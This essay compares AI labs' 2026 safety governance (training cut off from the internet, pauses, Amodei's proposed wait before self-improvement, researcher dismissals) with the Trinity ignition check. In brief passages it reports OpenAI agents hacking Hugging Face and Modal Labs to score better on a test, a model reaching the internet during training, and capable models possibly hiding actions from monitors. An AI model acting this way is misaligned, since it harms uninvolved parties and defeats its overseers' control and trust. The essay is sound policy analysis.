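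日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the safety measures that OpenAI published in November. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures are sensible, and removing the connection is a better safeguard than filtering it, since a filter works only if nobody has overlooked a gap.

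This is better evidence that a hurried organisation will stop for safety than anything from Trinity, where the longest delay was about ninety minutes. OpenAI had already reported "great cost and delays" from its security work in August, and it later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, calls the August effort legitimate.

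But OpenAI stopped in September because something had already gone wrong. It had identified the fault and could repair it within days, whereas measuring the nitrogen reaction in 1945 would have taken about eighteen months. No AI company is known to have stopped for that long over a doubt it did not know how to resolve.

The closest parallel in AI is OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold in mid-August while the company trained smaller models to see how they behaved. Kent recommended the same kind of cautious trial for colliders. Testing smaller models first helps only if the large model behaves like them.

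### A wait that applies to everyone

A company could pause for eleven days without falling far behind. At the rate of progress METR measured, a rival's models would be able to complete tasks about 7 per cent longer by the end of that time. After 90 days the tasks would be about 77 per cent longer, and few companies would pause for that long alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the industry may have to pace development to give society time to adapt. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would let each developer know what its rivals had to do.

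In November 2026, Amodei proposed writing such rules into law. The proposals have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. The government could block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

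Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already recommended part of this, namely that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The wait is the more interesting addition, because it sets aside time for the check. A reviewer would not have to persuade an impatient manager to delay, because the law would already require it, a protection nobody at Trinity had.

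The company has also begun to apply a version of the speed limit to itself, with a wait of only 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei is therefore asking for a law that imposes a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted on its own. The gap may have technical reasons, but it is also roughly what one would expect if competition limits how cautious a company can be.

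David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be using the law for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks had made a different objection, telling him to go ahead because Anthropic was itself the frontier and needed nobody's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium that same weekend. He said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe, and warned about competition from China.

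Sacks's September objection is partly right. OpenAI did stop on its own, so competition leaves a company some room for caution, and Anthropic could use more of that room than it does. But his argument works only for short delays. It also assumes that the leading company can set the pace, though another company takes the lead if that one stops.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A large company can easily afford auditors and resident evaluators, while a small one might struggle, so those rules could protect the leaders from competition. The wait, however, would apply when a company has a much stronger model than before, so it should affect the leaders most often, and it would give slower rivals time to catch up. Much would depend on how the law defined "much stronger", and the companies would surely try to influence that definition.

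Other critics want regulation but distrust the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning. He does not think the industry should police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. However, Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the September essay. Musk's response was mildly surprising, because Scientific American had earlier quoted someone who was sure he would never slow down.

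None of these rules would bind China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI before democracies do. He favours coordinating with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. The Americans had no such channel for warning Heisenberg in 1942. But a government that receives an incident report can still decide to continue its own work.

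### Who shares the danger?

People who build AI, like the physicists at Trinity, would suffer the worst outcomes along with everyone else, and some of them say so. Axios quotes Jacob Coxon of Anthropic as writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

In smaller disasters, the danger falls on people outside the project. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score better on a test that OpenAI was running. Neither company had agreed to take part. They were more like the ranchers near Trinity than like the physicists, although they suffered far less than the ranchers and learned what had happened much sooner.

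AI developers also stand to make a great deal of money, while success at Los Alamos could bring a scientist fame but not great wealth. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. When Anthropic made an earlier appeal for a slowdown, Scientific American reported that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. Their suspicion does not show that the warnings are insincere, but it makes them less persuasive. Teller's colleagues had no such reason to doubt him.

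A deeper difference would remain even if nobody made any money. Nitrogen behaves the same way whoever explodes the bomb, so if the air had been flammable, neither the Americans nor the Germans could have made their bomb safe by being more careful. Amodei, by contrast, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on its builders' choices. He rejects the picture of a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

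He is probably right, which is good news in that careful work can reduce the risk. But it also lets each developer believe that its own AI will be the safe one, and that the responsible thing is to build it before less careful rivals build theirs. Developers who all fear the same disaster can therefore race towards it. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem. He thinks a leading company can raise standards across the industry, but admits that being ahead also speeds everyone up.

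### Free to object?

Employees of AI companies can say far more in public than anyone at Los Alamos could. Szilard's petition never reached Truman, but anyone could read the July letter. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days after it appeared, and the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees also signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

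The military dispute also shows the limits of such objections. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. A company that refuses such work may only shift it to a rival. Anthropic's refusal concerned how people use AI, not whether a model might escape control, but a company that held back a model an army wanted would face much the same pressure.

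Signing a letter that one's employer endorses is also a weak test of the freedom to object. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 is a harder case. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

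The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three say he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

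OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Both accounts could be true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule by telling an outside evaluator something important about safety, which the company would see as a breach of trust and the researcher would see as part of the job. Developers do need such rules to protect their secrets from thieves and competitors. OpenAI also did not shut METR out afterwards, since it included METR among the embedded assessors it announced the next month.

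The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is correct. The three told OpenAI's safety oversight groups in a letter that they feared this had already happened. A cautious employee who knows only that colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may decide to tell the next evaluator less.

Teller never faced this problem, because he put his question to people the project had cleared to hear it, and Bethe could answer it without telling anyone outside. As a result, no outsider checked the answer. An AI company that wants independent review has to let employees discuss sensitive matters with people who do not work for it, so a dispute over what employees may say directly affects the review.

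### When the answer is unwelcome

Bethe's answer pleased almost everyone, but AI companies now regularly get answers they don't want. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

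OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that made its own product harder to release. But the rating only required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards; it did not prohibit release. If Bethe had found that the atmosphere would ignite, there would have been nothing to negotiate. A finding that an AI model is dangerous usually leads to a discussion about which safeguards would make it acceptable, and people who want to release the model can take part.

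The final decision may also rest with the people who would have to explain a delay to investors, as it does at OpenAI. Under the April 2025 version of its rules, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject the group's advice. OpenAI at least wrote down who decides, which nobody is known to have done for atmospheric ignition.

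Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He may well mean it. Compton remembered making a similar promise about the bomb, but it was never tested. Such a promise would be easier to rely on if the company said in advance what evidence would convince it to stop, and let someone else judge whether that evidence existed.

### A danger that comes back

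The wartime physicists needed favourable conditions only once, or at most again when someone designed a much larger bomb, whereas AI companies need them for every major new model.

Even a conscientious industry could eventually miss a check if it has to make many of them. Suppose that each new model has a 95 per cent chance of being properly checked before the dangerous step. By the fourteenth model, the chance that all of them were properly checked is below half. Four companies that each train three such models a year would reach that point in fourteen months. These figures are invented, and the chance of a proper check could change over time. Companies could become more reliable with practice, or they could become careless, because every check that finds nothing makes the next one look less necessary.

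Delays also add up. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up between a third and a half of the cycle. If the United States had a nine-month lead over China and China did not slow down, three 90-day waits would use up the lead. Supporters of a speed limit therefore need either an agreement with China or a way to decide which models are worth the wait. The later waits, which would apply to the most capable systems, would probably be the hardest to defend politically.

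The great advantage of repetition is that people can learn from failures they survive. OpenAI tightened its security after the July break-in and cut its training off from the internet after the September one. The physicists could not have learned from a mistake that ignited the atmosphere. AI developers may get many warnings before they build a system that could do irreparable harm, if the early failures are small and somebody notices them. Monitoring would have to keep detecting those failures, and a more capable model might be better at hiding what it does.
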